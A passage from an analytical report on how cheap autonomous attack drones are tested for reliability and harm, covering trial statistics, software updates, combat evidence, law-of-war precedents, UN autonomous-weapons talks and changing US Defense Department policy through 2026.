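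A crash is more likely to stop a programme when the aircraft is expensive. General Atomics paused all flights of its YFQ-42A, a large drone meant to accompany crewed fighters, after one crashed in April 2026, according to Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026). Testers would not suspend trials of cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones over one crash, and for most crashes that is sensible. But testers who expect crashes also need a way to notice one with an unfamiliar cause.

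### Software updates and old test results

Results from 2,995 flights apply to the software version used in those flights. If developers retrain the recognition model to detect a new type of camouflage, the new version may also start to misidentify farm machinery as armoured vehicles. The old flights are still good evidence about the motor, the fuze and any software that the update did not affect, but much weaker evidence about which objects the drone will attack.

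Generalizing from test results is particularly hard with machine learning, in which software learns from examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* warns that small changes in input can cause chaotic changes in how such systems behave. Testers therefore cannot safely assume that a drone which behaves well at noon and at dusk will behave well in between. The department describes fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past", and wants testing to continue after a weapon enters service.

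Updates can arrive faster than test results. At Gauntlet 1's pace of 800 sorties in two weeks, 2,995 flights would take seven and a half weeks, even if the whole range tested one type of drone. A company that revised its recognition software every month would always be fielding a version that had not completed the trial. Some companies revise their products much faster. Anduril says it sends out updates in real time, and Renegade, a Danish company that tests prototypes in Ukraine, changes its designs within days of hearing from operators, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

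Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the old and new versions of the software on the same recorded flights. If both versions make the same decision on 99,900 out of 100,000 pictures, people only need to examine the other 100 to see what the update changed. This takes little work and reliably catches old errors that have returned. It cannot reveal errors on objects that nobody has filmed, or show how the drone will fly once its software makes a different decision.

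How much retesting a drone needs depends on what changed. A correction to the battery display might need only a few flights, but a new recognition model might need most of the original trial to be repeated. The amount is a matter of judgment, and Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each American military service sets its own sample sizes and its own threshold for sufficient evidence when it assesses an AI system. One service could approve a drone after 60 flights without a failure while another required 3,000.

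### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) collects methods for testing weapons and other machines that act without continuous human control. It explains that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It warns that AI components whose workings are hidden may behave in unknown ways in untested situations. Three of the methods it proposes directly affect how many trials are needed.

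**Runtime assurance** uses a simpler program to monitor the weapon's main software during operation and take over if that software breaks a set limit. For example, the monitor could abort any attack outside the assigned area. Suppose 299 flights without a forbidden attack show that the main software starts one in less than 1 per cent of flights. In a separate trial, testers provoke 29 forbidden attacks and the monitor stops them all, which shows that it misses fewer than 10 per cent. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a forbidden attack goes ahead in less than 0.1 per cent of flights. Showing this takes 328 trials instead of 2,995, although the confidence falls from 95 to about 90 per cent.

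The same reasoning led fuze designers to use two independent safety features, and it has the same weakness here. If the main software and the monitor both rely on a satellite receiver that an enemy is spoofing, both will be wrong. A monitor that checks only the drone's position also can't stop an attack on a bus inside the permitted area.

**Continuous testing** spreads trials over the weapon's whole life, so each new version gets some testing and evidence accumulates in service. It suits frequently updated drones better than one large trial before approval does. But it can become an excuse to field a drone first and look for its errors later, so someone has to decide how much evidence the first version needs.

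**Adversarial testing** means deliberately trying to make the weapon fail, for instance with decoys, jamming or misleading markings. Suppose low sun causes a drone to attack civilian vans, but only one flight in a thousand meets the right combination of sun and van. Random flights would probably take months to reveal the problem, while testers who suspected it could stage it in a morning. They couldn't estimate from that test how often the error happens in combat, because they chose the conditions, but they would have found a failure that an enemy could also cause deliberately.

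The guidebook also recommends extensive simulation, which can supply far more trials than any test range. Developers need to check the simulator against real flights, or it may repeat the mistake of the Mark 14's depth recorder. If they build the simulated vehicles from the same pictures they used to train the drone, the drone will score very well because the simulation will omit the kinds of vehicle missing from its training.

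These proposals are sensible, but the guidebook is only advisory. It also excludes "automation of tasks for human-operated systems", which may leave out FPV drones with terminal guidance. The Pentagon is buying such drones in large numbers and could test them with the same methods.

### Combat as a test

Ukraine does much of its testing at the front, where drones face real jamming, bad weather and tired crews. Foreign companies also test their drones there. Neros sent its first Archer prototypes in September 2023 and changed the design in response to reports from the front. Anduril sent about 40 of its early Ghost drones, which struggled with Russian jamming, and delivered an improved model to the front in December 2023. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming could disrupt the drone's flight plans.

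A poor hit rate shows up quickly in combat. Ukraine's commander-in-chief counted 293,800 drone missions in February 2026, and 10,000 attack flights would be enough to estimate a 30 per cent hit rate to within one percentage point. If a radio stops working against a new jammer, the drop in hits should be noticeable within days.

Combat results can be misleading. American submariners thought that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded too early. The Bureau of Ordnance put the figure at no more than 2 per cent, because an early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. One official report in 1943 listed nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. Some captains had disabled the magnetic exploder against orders, and Cox writes that they exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Drone video settles many of these questions,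 but crews who earn points for confirmed hits may be tempted to overstate doubtful ones.

Unintended harm is much harder to detect. Let d be the probability that somebody notices and reports a harmful event. If the true harm rate is h, reports will arrive at a rate of only dh. With 95 per cent confidence, an army therefore needs about

n = 3 / (dh)

launches without a report to show that the harm rate is below h. If observers notice one harmful event in ten, the army needs about 30,000 launches to support a rate below 0.1 per cent. If they never notice any, no number of launches is enough.

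Ukraine could fly 30,000 missions in a few days, if all drone models and software versions are counted together. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows d, the share of errors that are detected. It is probably lowest when the video link fails and the software finishes the attack alone. A weapon can also destroy the evidence of its own error. The US submarine *Tang* sank in 1944 when one of its torpedoes circled back and hit it. A circling torpedo also sank the *Tullibee* that year, but that torpedo's model is still unknown.

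Outside buyers have even less information. Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that information about the effectiveness of weapons is restricted under state secrecy laws. A manufacturer can therefore advertise its drone as combat-proven without giving a failure rate, and a foreign army may have no way to check the claim.

Misses and harm also have different consequences in combat testing. If a drone has a harm rate of 1 per cent, a trial of 2,995 combat launches will harm people or property about 30 times. The same trial on a range with dummy vehicles would harm nobody. Delay is also dangerous, because a two-month trial would leave soldiers without a drone that might save their lives. That danger is a good reason to send terminal guidance to the front early, because a pilot still chooses the target. It is a weaker reason to let untested software choose targets, because pilots can keep choosing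 them while the trials continue.

Ukraine could learn more about harm during combat, without separate trials, by having a second drone watch a random 1 per cent of attacks, including those in which the first drone loses its link. If all 293,800 missions in February had been attacks, this would have produced about 2,900 observations, almost enough to test for a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. The sample would have to be random, because observers who followed only the easiest flights would miss the most likely errors. Watching these attacks would take reconnaissance crews away from other work.

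Developers could also run target-selection software on reconnaissance drones without connecting it to a weapon. The software would record which objects it would have attacked, and analysts could compare its choices with what was there. Reconnaissance drones pass many civilian vehicles that attack pilots never film, and most of these drones return with their original video.

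## What the law of war says about weapons that fail

The law of war sets no permitted rate at which a weapon may attack the wrong thing, so a military lawyer reviewing a new drone has no legal threshold to compare its test results with. The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They govern people's decisions about a weapon, such as where to use it and what to check beforehand, so the same unreliable drone can be lawful to use in one place and unlawful in another.

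### The rules on unreliable weapons

Article 51 of the protocol bans indiscriminate attacks, which by their nature strike military targets and civilians without distinction. An army makes such an attack if it shells a whole town because a few soldiers are hiding there, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave the example of the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, whose crews could hit London but could not choose which part of it.

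The same article sets out the rule of proportionality, which bans attacks that the attacker expects to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choosing weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs.

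Whether someone has broken these rules depends on what they knew or should have known, so an accident is not necessarily a violation. If a motor in good condition fails without warning and the drone falls on a house, the commander may have done nothing wrong. A commander who sends a drone to search a busy road, knowing that it often mistakes buses for armoured vehicles, has a much weaker defence.

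An army could therefore be tempted not to find out how its drones fail. Article 36 partly prevents this by requiring states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while engineers are studying and developing the weapon, and also applies to a state that buys the weapon from abroad. But Article 36 does not specify any particular tests or how much evidence is enough.

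Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, while the United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not. The United States still accepts the bans on indiscriminate attacks and inherently indiscriminate weapons as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the United States has also reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

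Membership of the protocol is a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a UN transcript of one session of talks in Geneva, records Ukraine's delegate saying that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none.

None of these three articles mentions a weapon's price. A $1,000 drone and a $1 million missile are subject to the same bans and the same review, and a low price does not excuse hitting civilians.

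### The rockets fired at Zagreb

The best-known judgment on an inaccurate weapon concerns Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb region in Croatia. On 2 and 3 May 1995, his forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2007 and sentenced him to 35 years.

The Orkan was an unguided rocket, and each one fired at Zagreb scattered 288 bomblets over about two hectares. The launchers were about 50 kilometres away, near the limit of the rocket's range, where it could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. If a rocket was equally likely to burst anywhere within a kilometre of its aim point, its bomblets had less than a 1 per cent chance of covering a particular building. The defence argued that the city contained military targets, but the judges considered this irrelevant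 because the rocket could not hit a specific target from that distance.

The judges called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon, but they based this on its characteristics and the range "in this specific instance". They did not say that it would be unlawful against a tank column in open country, or that a rocket with an error of 500 metres would have been acceptable. They also convicted Martić of deliberately attacking civilians, so the case does not show how a court would treat a commander who tried to hit a military target with an inaccurate weapon.

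A poor hit rate alone did not make the attack unlawful. A drone that reaches its target once in a hundred flights and crashes unarmed in a field the other 99 times would have roughly the Orkan's accuracy, but it would endanger very few people. The Orkan released its bomblets whether or not it was on target, and homes and streets surrounded Zagreb's military targets. The legal judgment, like the earlier arithmetic, depends on whether a failure only loses the user a weapon or harms somebody else.

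In 2011, in the same tribunal's case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from any military target as evidence of an unlawful attack on the town of Knin. The appeals judges rejected this limit in 2012 because the trial judges had not linked it to any evidence, but they did not set a different one.

### Poor recognition in a desert and in a town

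The recognition software in the earlier example finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. Suppose an army launches drones that attack whatever this software flags, with no operator to check.

In a stretch of desert where nine vehicles in ten are military, 99.8 per cent of the vehicles the software flags will be military. An attack there would probably be lawful if the army had good evidence about the traffic and kept the drones inside the area. The drone is therefore not an unlawful weapon in itself, because it has at least one realistic lawful use.

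In a town where only 20 in 1,000 vehicles are military, slightly more than half of the vehicles the software flags will be civilian. The army could argue that its drones do distinguish between targets, since the software is almost 50 times as likely to flag a given military vehicle as a given civilian one. But the drones would still attack more civilian vehicles than military ones, and the commander would have no good reason to think that any particular drone would hit a military objective. A court that followed the reasoning in Martić would probably call this an indiscriminate attack.

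The high confidence threshold in the earlier example is a harder case. With that setting, the drones attack 14 military vehicles and two civilian ones. If lawyers treat the attacks on the civilian vehicles as expected incidental harm, they apply the rule of proportionality, and the commander may accept the harm if destroying the military vehicles is important enough. If they treat those attacks as a failure to verify targets, they ask whether anything practicable would have prevented the mistakes, such as having an operator approve each attack. The second approach is stricter wherever the radio link works. Either way, they need the error rate for that town, which a trial in the desert would not give them.

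The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it has a similar presumption for objects normally put to civilian use, such as houses and schools. It does not define how much doubt triggers these presumptions. In the earlier rule for setting a threshold, H was the weight the user gives to a wrong attack. An army that set H to zero would be ignoring the law, but the law does not specify what H should be.

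Even an attack in a desert can endanger people the law protects. A drone with a navigation error may search a village instead, and refugees may drive into an area that was empty in the morning. If the software looks for people, it may also attack soldiers who are trying to surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions risks to wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

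### Cluster munitions and the 1 per cent limit

Governments have already argued about how often a cheap weapon may fail, in debates over cluster munitions. These are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. An army can accept some duds, which fail to explode, because the other submunitions still cover the target. But the duds stay in the ground and injure farmers and children, sometimes decades later.

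In June 2008 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Too few replacements that met the limit were ready as the deadline approached. In November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, dropped the deadline and let commanders approve the use of older stocks until better weapons could replace them. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that it said had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. Congress had restricted exports of cluster munitions with dud rates above 1 per cent, but President Biden waived the restriction.

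When many submunitions are fired, a small difference in the dud rate can mean thousands more duds. Ten thousand artillery shells with 72 submunitions each would leave about 7,200 duds at a rate of 1 per cent, 17,000 at 2.35 per cent and 72,000 at 10 per cent.

Submunitions have often failed at much higher rates in war than in tests. The M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct fuze, had a reputation for failing only about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers who studied strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated that 5 to 10 per cent had failed there. Submunitions fail more often when they land in mud or sand, catch in trees, or come from old stocks.

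The main problem was that testers used a flat, hard range, which did not resemble a Lebanese orchard. They could run enough trials cheaply. To support a failure rate below 1 per cent, they needed 299 trials without a failure, and five shells release 360 submunitions.

The states that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 considered a percentage limit but chose design criteria instead. A weapon with explosive submunitions escapes the treaty's ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

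- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector can check most of these conditions from the design, without relying on the manufacturer's test results. The conditions also limit the number of duds a munition can leave, even if every submunition fails. But the requirement to detect a single target sets no minimum accuracy for the sensor. The treaty allows shells such as Germany's SMArt 155, whose two submunitions search for vehicles as they descend, without limiting how often the submunitions may attack a civilian truck. The negotiators were worried about duds and explosions over a wide area, and the criteria address both much better than they address recognition errors.

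The United States, Russia and Ukraine have not joined the convention. Diplomacy over it continues, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) describes meetings on cluster munitions in Laos that autumn.

For autonomous drones, the history of cluster munitions supports rules about design and use over a single failure rate. For example, a rule could require a fuze that returns to a safe state, or limit the drone's search to a fixed area. The ICRC has proposed a rule of this kind for targets, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying soldiers, but a drone may not be able to tell when the soldiers have got off and the bus is civilian again. The ICRC's rule would exclude buses as targets altogether. A drone could still mistake a bus for an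 armoured vehicle, so someone would have to measure how often that happened.

### When cheap drones make the duty stricter

Price does affect what the law requires in one way, by helping determine which precautions are feasible. In the earlier example, a stricter confidence threshold cost about 100 times as much per civilian vehicle spared with $100,000 missiles as with $1,000 drones. A commander with five missiles left can reasonably say that wasting them on doubtful targets is not practicable, but that argument is much less convincing from a commander with 500 drones.

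Most military lawyers hold that an army which owns some guided bombs does not have to use them in every attack, partly because it may need them later for targets close to civilians. An army with plenty of accurate drones has less reason to save them. Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who could use either an imperfect drone or unguided artillery may sometimes have to choose the drone. In the earlier comparison, attacking ten targets caused an average of 0.7 harmful events with drones and three with shells.

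Cheap drones can also provide better information before an attack. A second drone could view a suspected target from another angle, or stay behind to warn the operator if civilians arrive. These precautions require cheap reconnaissance drones, whatever weapon carries out the strike. An attack drone's own low price matters when it aborts an attack and cannot fly home.

Having many drones does not make every precaution feasible. A team with one pilot and one free radio channel can fly only one drone at a time, and soldiers facing an approaching tank may have no time for a second look. The law takes account of these limits. But an army would struggle to argue both that its drones are so cheap that it need not care whether they fail and that they are too valuable to lose by holding fire.

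### Reliability at the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement.

The December 2025 *Rolling text*, a draft by the experts of the GGE on LAWS, would have banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states were also to test these weapons, including in realistic simulations, and to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft did not specify a failure rate, mention price, or use the words "predictable" or "reliable".

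By July 2026, according to the ICRC, the draft required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions. The ICRC saw these requirements as a practical way to apply the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

Delegates who met in Geneva from 31 August disagreed about what the words "predictable" and "reliable" required. Singapore's delegate noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. Singapore and Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". The British delegate said that "predictable" had no distinct legal meaning, though it was widely used as a technical term. Ukraine, which has more experience of unreliable drones than almost any other state, wanted to keep both words. It called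 the requirement common sense because any responsible user would want a reliable weapon.

The question about the standard was fair, because "adequately reliable" could describe a cheap drone that hits its target three times in ten or a drone that attacks a civilian vehicle less than once in a thousand flights. The draft would have been clearer if it had distinguished failing to hit the target from hitting something else.

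The experts also disagreed about modified weapons. The December draft called for a new legal review if a modification had a significant effect on how the weapon selected or attacked targets. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, wanted to delete "significant", while Britain proposed replacing it with "material". If a company retrains its recognition software every month, the wording could determine whether lawyers review the weapon twelve times a year or not at all. To help reviews keep up with updates, Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies during development, although the companies would not have to follow their advice.

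*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September, the last scheduled day of the talks, that three diplomats doubted the states would reach agreement. The states did agree, but only after major cuts to the text. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, as well as a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

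Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria complaining about last-minute deletions. Russia's delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

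The deletions did not make unreliable weapons lawful, because the report was not binding and the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks still apply. Before the states adopted the report by consensus, Turkey said it understood the text to create no new obligations, according to another UN transcript. But the deleted sentence was the draft's clearest statement that an autonomous weapon has to be reliable, and later negotiators could have developed it into a more exact standard.

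The chair also recorded an understanding that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on how its users normally operate it. A drone that can select and attack targets on its own would therefore count as autonomous even if an operator currently approves every attack. As under the American definition, an operator can select a particular group of targets but not a whole class of them.

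The parties to the convention met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, without committing to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. Because any party can block a consensus, the two governments that removed the reliability requirement would have to agree to restore it.

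## American testing rules for cheap autonomous weapons since 2023

American diplomats helped remove the word "reliable" from the UN text, but Pentagon policy still requires autonomous weapons to work in realistic conditions. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, calls for enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that they will. Since 2025 the department's leaders have kept that requirement but dropped other checks on small drones, halved the office that oversees realistic testing, and told officials to treat slow approvals as a danger in themselves.

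### What the 2023 directive requires

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through "rigorous" hardware and software checks and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. Testers must check whether the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and look for behaviour its designers did not anticipate. These requirements apply equally to a drone ordered from a commercial catalogue and a missile that takes ten years to develop.

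The directive does not set a number of trials, a permitted failure rate, or any other threshold for risk or reliability. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive does rule out the interpretation that a weapon must reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

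The senior review is meant to catch inadequate testing. Before formal development, three officials verify that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets" and that the planned tests are rigorous enough given the harm a mistake could cause. Before the weapon enters service, three officials verify that testers have assessed it in realistic conditions and that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change beyond what the earlier approval covers. Retraining a drone's software to recognise tanks under new camouflage might not require a new review, but teaching it to attack trucks as well probably would.

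The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review, but skipping the senior review removes a chance for officials to notice poor testing.

The directive's requirements do not vary with a weapon's price. Cost matters only indirectly, because the operational testing director must approve the test plans of major programmes, which the department identifies largely by their total cost. The requirements depend much more on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, as the table shows for several kinds of cheap drone.

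| Cheap drone | Testing under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target | Probably not required | No |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance, after a pilot picks the target | Required | No |
| Supervised interceptor that picks out drones attacking a base | Required | No |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | Required | No |
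| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Required | Yes, unless waived |

The first kind is probably outside the directive, because the directive excludes munitions "manually guided by the operator" and gives wire-guided ones as an example. An FPV drone on a fibre-optic cable closely fits that description, although other American rules on safety and legal review still apply to it. Adding a $70 guidance module would bring the drone under the directive's testing rules but would not trigger a senior review.

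In 2023, the Defense Department extended the exemption for supervised defensive weapons to those that protect uncrewed vehicles. These weapons may attack equipment but not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

Some weapons able to operate fully autonomously officially count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one, so the exemption depends on the department's intentions as well as the software. Programmes must document why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before it enters service. Outsiders can rarely check these decisions because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according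 to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

### The July 2025 memo on small drones

The biggest change for cheap drones came in *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a Department of Defense memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 10 July. Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and should be "cheap, rapidly replaceable, and categorized as consumable". He told the military services to "modify or delete all internal policies overregulating procurement, testing, training, and fielding" of small drones if those policies were inconsistent with the memo.

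"Small" means Groups 1 and 2 in the Pentagon's classification, which cover drones weighing up to about 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Because the limit is based on weight rather than price, it includes Skydio's $39,800 reconnaissance quadcopter but not the much heavier LUCAS attack drone, which may cost as little as $10,000.

| Check on small drones | Position under the memo |
|---|---|
| Airworthiness certification | Removed, "with few exceptions" |
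| Material release | Removed, "with few exceptions" |
| Joint minimum training standards for operators | Removed; each service sets its own |
| Cybersecurity authorisation | Kept; colonels and navy captains may grant it |
| Approval by a weapons board to arm a drone | Kept; boards must respond within 30 days |
| Battery certification | Kept; should take no more than a week |
| Operational testing | Kept; must "accelerate" and "streamline" safe arming |
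| Legal review | Not mentioned |
| Testing and senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Not mentioned |

The memo also exempted small drones from a NATO standard listed as STANAG 4856. This is probably a mistake for STANAG 4586, which helps allies' drones and control stations work together. If so, the exemption makes little difference to safety.

The loss of material release is more serious. At this step, officials confirm that equipment is safe and suitable to issue to troops. Without it, the weapons boards bear more of the responsibility for safety. They must respond to a request within 30 days, but a full trial to detect rare harm would take more than seven weeks at the pace of the first Drone Dominance trials. A board can still respond by refusing the request or asking for more evidence.

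It is reasonable to compare small drones to munitions when deciding whether each one needs an aircraft's paperwork. But munitions have strict safety rules of their own, including a one-in-a-million limit on the chance that a fuze arms too early. If a drone is a munition, it should meet those rules instead of the aircraft rules. The memo removed several aircraft rules, and the only munitions rule it specified in their place was the need for a weapons board's approval.

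The memo gave no one new authority to test lethal autonomous drones. Colonels and their equivalents may buy, test and train with small drones, but their authority over autonomous ones covers only "non-lethal" models in "controlled environments". A lethal autonomous drone still needs senior review. The services also cannot use the memo to rescind Directive 3000.09, which applies to the whole department, because the memo lets them change only their own internal policies.

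The two documents conflict most over software updates. Hegseth wanted units to install new software "within hours after an automated cybersecurity validation", and developers to retrain their models every night on data from the day's flights. A cybersecurity check cannot reveal that a retrained model has started to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles. The directive requires "appropriate" testing after such changes. Replaying recorded flights overnight might satisfy both documents, but it would not test the new model in the air. Hegseth also wanted programme managers rated on "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness", which gives them a reason to keep the retesting short.

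Hegseth issued the memo mainly because America's adversaries were producing millions of cheap drones a year while American units lacked the small armed drones they needed. He blamed the previous administration's "red tape", called risk-avoidance the department's "major risk", and set a goal of supplying every squad with expendable drones by the end of 2026. His argument about speed has some merit, since a drone can be obsolete before a slow approval process finishes.

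Some of the memo's orders should make testing easier. The services had to budget for tests of small drones, designate at least three national ranges with varied terrain, and allow live-fire and swarm trials. They also had to set up teams to work out how an enemy might defeat the drones. These measures could supply much of the evidence needed to assess autonomous weapons, if testers record false attacks as well as hits.

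### Cuts to the operational testing office

Six weeks before the drone memo, Hegseth had ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant work, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would make further cuts to the office, reducing its funding by two-thirds.

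The cuts have little direct effect on test plans for small batches of cheap drones, because the office normally didn't have to approve those plans. The services run their own trials and can continue to. But Directive 3000.09 also gives the office duties that affect every autonomous weapon. It oversees the standards for realistic testing and decides what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use. It can also order further tests when new software changes how a weapon behaves. Frequent updates to cheap drones would give the office more of this work while it is losing staff.

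The services also have a stake in the weapons they test, because they choose and buy them. An independent office is most useful when a service wants to field a weapon quickly and its own testers have found a problem.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

In an artificial intelligence strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, made speed the main measure of success (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

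The strategy does not define "alignment". In AI research the word usually means that software pursues the goals its developers intended, so the sentence could cover a drone that learns to attack the wrong things. It could also refer to agreement between Pentagon offices. Either way, Hegseth told officials to accept a risk without estimating its size or setting a limit on it. A drone that attacks buses would need a very different limit from a late software update for a logistics office.

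Another passage calls for the department to "eliminate blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever slows testers down, such as a shortage of ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw testing rules as a blocker. Officials could cite the sentence to argue for either more testing or less.

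The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". This power could matter more than the wording on alignment, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review and provides no waiver for testing. The strategy does not mention the directive or specify which document prevails. If the board's authority extends to weapons, it could in principle waive the directive's tests.

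Hegseth justified this by describing military AI as a race in which commercial technology changes faster than the department can approve it. The strategy instead proposes to learn from use, by giving operators software and collecting their reactions "within days not years". That works well for a planning tool whose mistakes an officer can see and correct, but much less well for a drone that attacks after losing its video link, because its mistakes may go unseen.

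Ender's Foundry, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, could help with testing. It is meant to speed up AI simulation and the exchange of results between simulations and real operations.

### The order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires an annual review of the directive.

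NSPM-11 gives reasons both for loosening the rules in the new directive and for keeping them strict. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for "rigorous" measures that include "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", and for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is a demanding standard for a $1,000 drone. If officials took it literally, they would have to test a drone designed for summer fields in snow and over towns as well.

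The order also called for standard methods of testing national security AI, due within 120 days, and for a plan that includes a test range. Each military service sets its own sample sizes, a problem that standard methods would help address. However, the department may keep the methods secret, since the order calls for publication only "where appropriate".

The White House gave three main reasons for the memorandum: earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", they had left the military dependent on single suppliers, and rival states were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI is "surging", but none of these reasons concerns the price of the weapons.

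The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It could have issued one without announcing it, although it made the 2023 version public. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to the requirements an autonomous weapon must meet. Public documents do not show which tests, if any, the department now considers unnecessary barriers.

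Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the order a week after Trump signed it, arguing in a letter to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could weaken safeguards against friendly fire and civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). He asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons based in or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Replicator drone programme, had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

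There was no new text yet, so Gallego was criticising the ninety-day deadline and the policy direction. Ninety days is enough to revise a document of this length, and part of the old directive needs clarifying, such as its treatment of frequent software updates. But ninety days is too short to run new trials and learn from them, so the department would have had to rely on existing evidence.

### What Congress has required and proposed

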